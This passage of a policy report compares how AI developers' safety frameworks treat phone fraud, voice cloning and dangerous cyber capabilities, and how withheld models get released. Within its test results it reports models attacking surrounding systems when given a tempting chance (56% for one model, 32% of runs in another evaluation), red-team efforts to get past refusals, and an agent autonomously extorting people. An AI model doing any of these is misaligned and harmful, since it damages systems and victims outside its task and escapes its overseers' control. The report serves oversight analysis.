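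Social engineering appears once in OpenAI's current framework, under "Long-range Autonomy." This category covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including deceiving people where the plan requires it. OpenAI is researching this ability but has set no High or Critical threshold for it. The framework treats the deception as one step in a larger attack, so a simple scam call asking for bail money would not count.

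### Why phone fraud falls below the thresholds

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. OpenAI has not published an assessment of phone fraud against them, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on the evidence about automated scams.

| Criterion | What it requires | Automated phone fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | There is a path, but it leads to many separate losses |
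| Measurable | Tests that closely track the danger | Partly, through role-play and simulation |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Far below |
| Net new | Not achievable with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Probably met, because AI can replace the human callers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm nobody can repair | Often met, because stolen money moves quickly |

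Phone fraud clearly does not meet the severity threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which means at least $200 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses of all kinds to the FBI in 2025, about a tenth of that minimum, so even a product that doubled all reported losses would fall far short. At $5,000 each, it would take 40 million victims to reach $200 billion.

OpenAI says it set a high bar for its framework so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. This division is reasonable, but it leaves the smaller harms without the parts of the framework that make it hard to ignore: a threshold set in advance, a written report on safeguards and a named person who accepts the residual risk.

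A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to covering deception. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 to explain how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, but sets capability tiers only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

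The definition of manipulation also focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Ordinary fraud could fit the definition's opening words, "strategic distortion of human behavior," but none of the examples is a scam against an individual.

This document sets a lower harm threshold, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the earlier example, where 4,000 people a month each lose $5,000, losses would take more than four years to reach $1 billion, and it is hard to see thousands of unrelated calls as one incident.

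The document also covers loss of control, which includes an AI acting autonomously in ways that would be extortion or theft if a person did them. An agent that decided by itself to phone people and demand money could count, but one that made the same calls on a scammer's orders probably would not.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as weapons development and AI. Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, so impersonation falls outside the scaling policy.

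The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, contained a firm form of denial. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

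Anthropic's argument resembles the argument that scammers denied one calling service will use another. It has some force for catastrophic risk, because one careless developer could endanger everyone. It has less force for phone fraud, because each product that doesn't call strangers at least avoids adding its own victims. Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

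Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. Google describes this part of the framework as exploratory. Google can deploy a model that reaches the threshold only if its internal governance bodies find the remaining risk acceptable, so the framework can lead to denial.

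A voice agent that could reliably talk people out of their savings might reach that threshold, but only if the expected harm were on a severe scale. Google restricts its own phone agent much more than the threshold would require. Gemini calls only verified businesses, although nobody has suggested that routine calls, such as booking a haircut, could cause catastrophic harm.

One of Microsoft's two systems, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025, tracks weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, but not voice. Microsoft committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Executive officers or their delegates make the decision.

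Voice falls under the other system, which reviews particular products and uses. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI examines "sensitive uses," those that could affect people's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights. After reviewing its voice-cloning service this way, Microsoft restricted it to approved customers and purposes under a program called Limited Access. The same process led to the requirement for the speaker's recorded consent.

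The product reviews have also led to outright denial. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew face analysis features that were supposed to infer people's emotions, citing privacy concerns and the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. This kind of review would suit a calling agent well, because reviewers can ask who will receive the calls without having to show that billions of dollars are at stake.

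Meta's first *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta would not release a model it rated High, and would stop developing one it rated Critical, until mitigations reduced the risk. Senior leaders made the final decision. The cybersecurity risks included widespread economic damage from automated scams, and Meta gave romance-baiting as an example. Gressel and colleagues found that people complied with an AI more often than with a human in this type of scam.

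Meta's framework was therefore unusual in treating fraud against individuals as a possible catastrophe. But the scenario required a model to automate the whole scam and cause damage on a very large scale, so one misused call placed by Muse would fall far short of that threshold.

| Policy | Can it require denial? | Who decides | Voice and impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes, for the three tracked dangers | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Left to usage policies |
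| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Only conditionally since version 3.0 | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Left to the Usage Policy |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Internal governance bodies | Only as manipulation causing severe harm |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, by pausing | Executive officers or delegates | Not covered |
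| Microsoft, sensitive uses and Limited Access | Yes, for a product, customer or use | Office of Responsible AI, with senior leaders | Covered, including voice cloning |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Yes, at High and Critical | Senior leaders | Large-scale automated scams |

Everyone in the third column works for the company that wants to sell the product, except any outside members of OpenAI's board.

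### Withholding a whole model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

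Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so one of the year's most prominent denials came from the company's judgement about a particular model. A developer can be stricter than its written policy requires.

Restricting the whole model was simple to enforce, because outsiders without access to Mythos Preview cannot prompt it to do anything. However, the restriction shut out both people who wanted to break into a bank and people with harmless uses, such as translating a letter.

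OpenAI took a narrower approach with GPT-6 Astra five months later. It released the model widely but gave a small group of testers first access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. This is partial denial, like limiting a calling agent to phoning businesses. It preserves more of the product's value, but OpenAI's safeguards must detect requests for help with an attack, however users word them. Restricting a phone tool is easier because it only requires checking the number.

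### Removing material from training

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to withhold hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material on cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

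| Model | Hacking test score | Gain over the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 33% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, material removed | 81% | 48 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, material kept | 90.5% | 57.5 points |

The removal took away 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model would have gained, about a sixth. The share of tasks it failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which would frustrate some attackers. But the model can still do most of what Moonshot tried to withhold, so the removal was in effect a mitigation. A likely explanation is that hacking draws on general programming and reasoning skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

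When a developer publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot did in November, users can remove safety filters or train away refusals. Filtering the training data has an advantage over most other safeguards because users have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. They can still do this with enough suitable data, and they do not need Moonshot's permission.

OpenAI's framework lists training-data filtering as a possible safeguard. Filtering would probably work poorly against voice cloning, because a speech model learns to imitate voices by hearing many different speakers, and there is no separate set of impersonation material to remove. A developer could train a model on only a few consenting actors, but the model might then speak less naturally.

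### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. An amendment that took effect on July 27 added the ban to the EU's AI Act, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that engage in prohibited practices under the act risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

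Lawmakers had recently seen a developer try safeguards. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced huge numbers of sexualized images of real women and children. The social network X first limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. X later added more restrictions, but many of the images had already spread.

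The balance of harm and benefit also differs between phone calling and apps built to undress people in photographs without their consent. Most calls from an assistant are useful, so a ban on calling would deprive honest users of a great deal. An undressing app has almost no honest users, so safeguards that stopped all the abuse would block nearly all of its use. Its victims also cannot get the images back, and they have no way to stop the abuse as it happens, as a person can by hanging up on a call.

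Lawmakers banned nudification apps but required mitigations for general image generators. These generators can produce the same pictures, but banning them all would destroy much more of value, so lawmakers instead prohibited companies from marketing systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent such images.

The same division could apply to voice. PlugValley, the subscription service for tricking people into reading out login codes, resembles a nudification app because it has hardly any legitimate use. Retell AI's calling service is closer to a general image generator. The AI Act may already prohibit services like PlugValley, because since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause them significant harm. But a fine under the Act is unlikely to deter criminals who sell fraud tools.

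Lawmakers have not banned voice cloning itself, which can restore a patient's own voice. In the United States, the FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices allows calls that use them if the recipient consents.

An EU ban has an advantage over a company's policy because it applies to every company selling there. When OpenAI withholds a feature, competitors may gain customers by offering it. A ban weakens the excuse that someone else would have released the product anyway, though people can still run image models they have already downloaded.

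### How a denial is reversed

OpenAI's framework requires more than a general assurance before a model rated High can be released. It lists claims a developer could make about its safeguards and ways to test each one. OpenAI wrote these with weapons and cyberattacks in mind, but they are easy to apply to a calling feature.

| Claim | Evidence OpenAI suggests | Equivalent for phone calls |
|---|---|---|
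| Users cannot get harmful help | How much effort testers need to get past refusals | Hours of work before the agent will pose as a bank |
| Monitoring catches misuse in time | Share of misuse detected, and how quickly staff respond | Scam calls completed before the account closes |
| Only trustworthy users have access | Abuse detected while access widens gradually to more users | Scam calls detected as each new group of users gains access |

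OpenAI used this kind of evidence to lift its hold on Astra after about four weeks. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model.

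By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In tests against a well-protected browser and operating system, the model had found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the breach of Hugging Face. A large training run for future versions stayed on hold until August 28.

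OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release and cited two test results. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

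At 91.5%, about one disallowed request in 12 still got past the model's own training. OpenAI relied on classifiers, monitoring and account restrictions to catch the rest, and left the detailed results to a later system card. OpenAI's figure of zero on the test of tempting targets would also have given a reviewer too favorable a picture if it were the only evidence they saw. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, which measured different behavior, Astra tried to attack outsiders in 32% of runs, though it often said the results it saw were fabricated.

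OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules during the hold. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress. OpenAI announced Astra's release 16 days later, still citing the Preparedness Framework. A company has a clear conflict of interest when it defines the standard while deciding whether its own product meets it, even if it acts carefully.

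Outside checks are mostly optional. OpenAI's framework provides for independent testing when the company thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. Its Safety Advisory Group may also seek outside opinions. Anthropic's policy relies on a "strong argument" that a model is safe, which the company publishes in Risk Reports. When a model reaches the policy's threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans a review by at least one expert outside party with no stake in the outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks third parties should ideally decide.

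A competitor's release can also end a denial. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions partly address the worry that companies will use each other as an excuse to lower safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

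Anthropic planned to introduce new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which would be less dangerous than Mythos Preview, and refine them there before offering models as capable as Mythos widely. A developer of calling agents could similarly test its fraud filters on calls to businesses, such as restaurants, before allowing calls to private people. These tests would give incomplete evidence, because few scammers would use an agent limited to such calls.

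Denials below the level of these policies have no such procedure. OpenAI did not say what results it would need before restoring ChatGPT agent's memory or relaxing supervision on sensitive sites, although for supervision it mentioned improvements in other mitigations and lessons from deployment. It has since loosened both limits in newer products. When it decided in 2025 to sell cloned voices to more customers, it likewise published no test showing that its 2024 concerns no longer applied.

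OpenAI promises to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before giving the model additional tools. A phone line would be such a tool, so adding one to ChatGPT's voice mode should prompt a review. However, OpenAI's promise covers hacking, and OpenAI does not mention fraud in it.

Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company must record why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that conclusion. For its most capable models in the EU, it also considers every six months whether to update its risk report. OpenAI has no comparable obligation to reconsider a feature it has withheld, so a useful feature could stay off the market long after the reason for withholding it has gone.

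The European Commission must assess once a year whether the AI Act's list of prohibited practices needs to change, but it cannot remove the ban on nudification apps by itself. Removing it would take a new law, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments would both have to approve.
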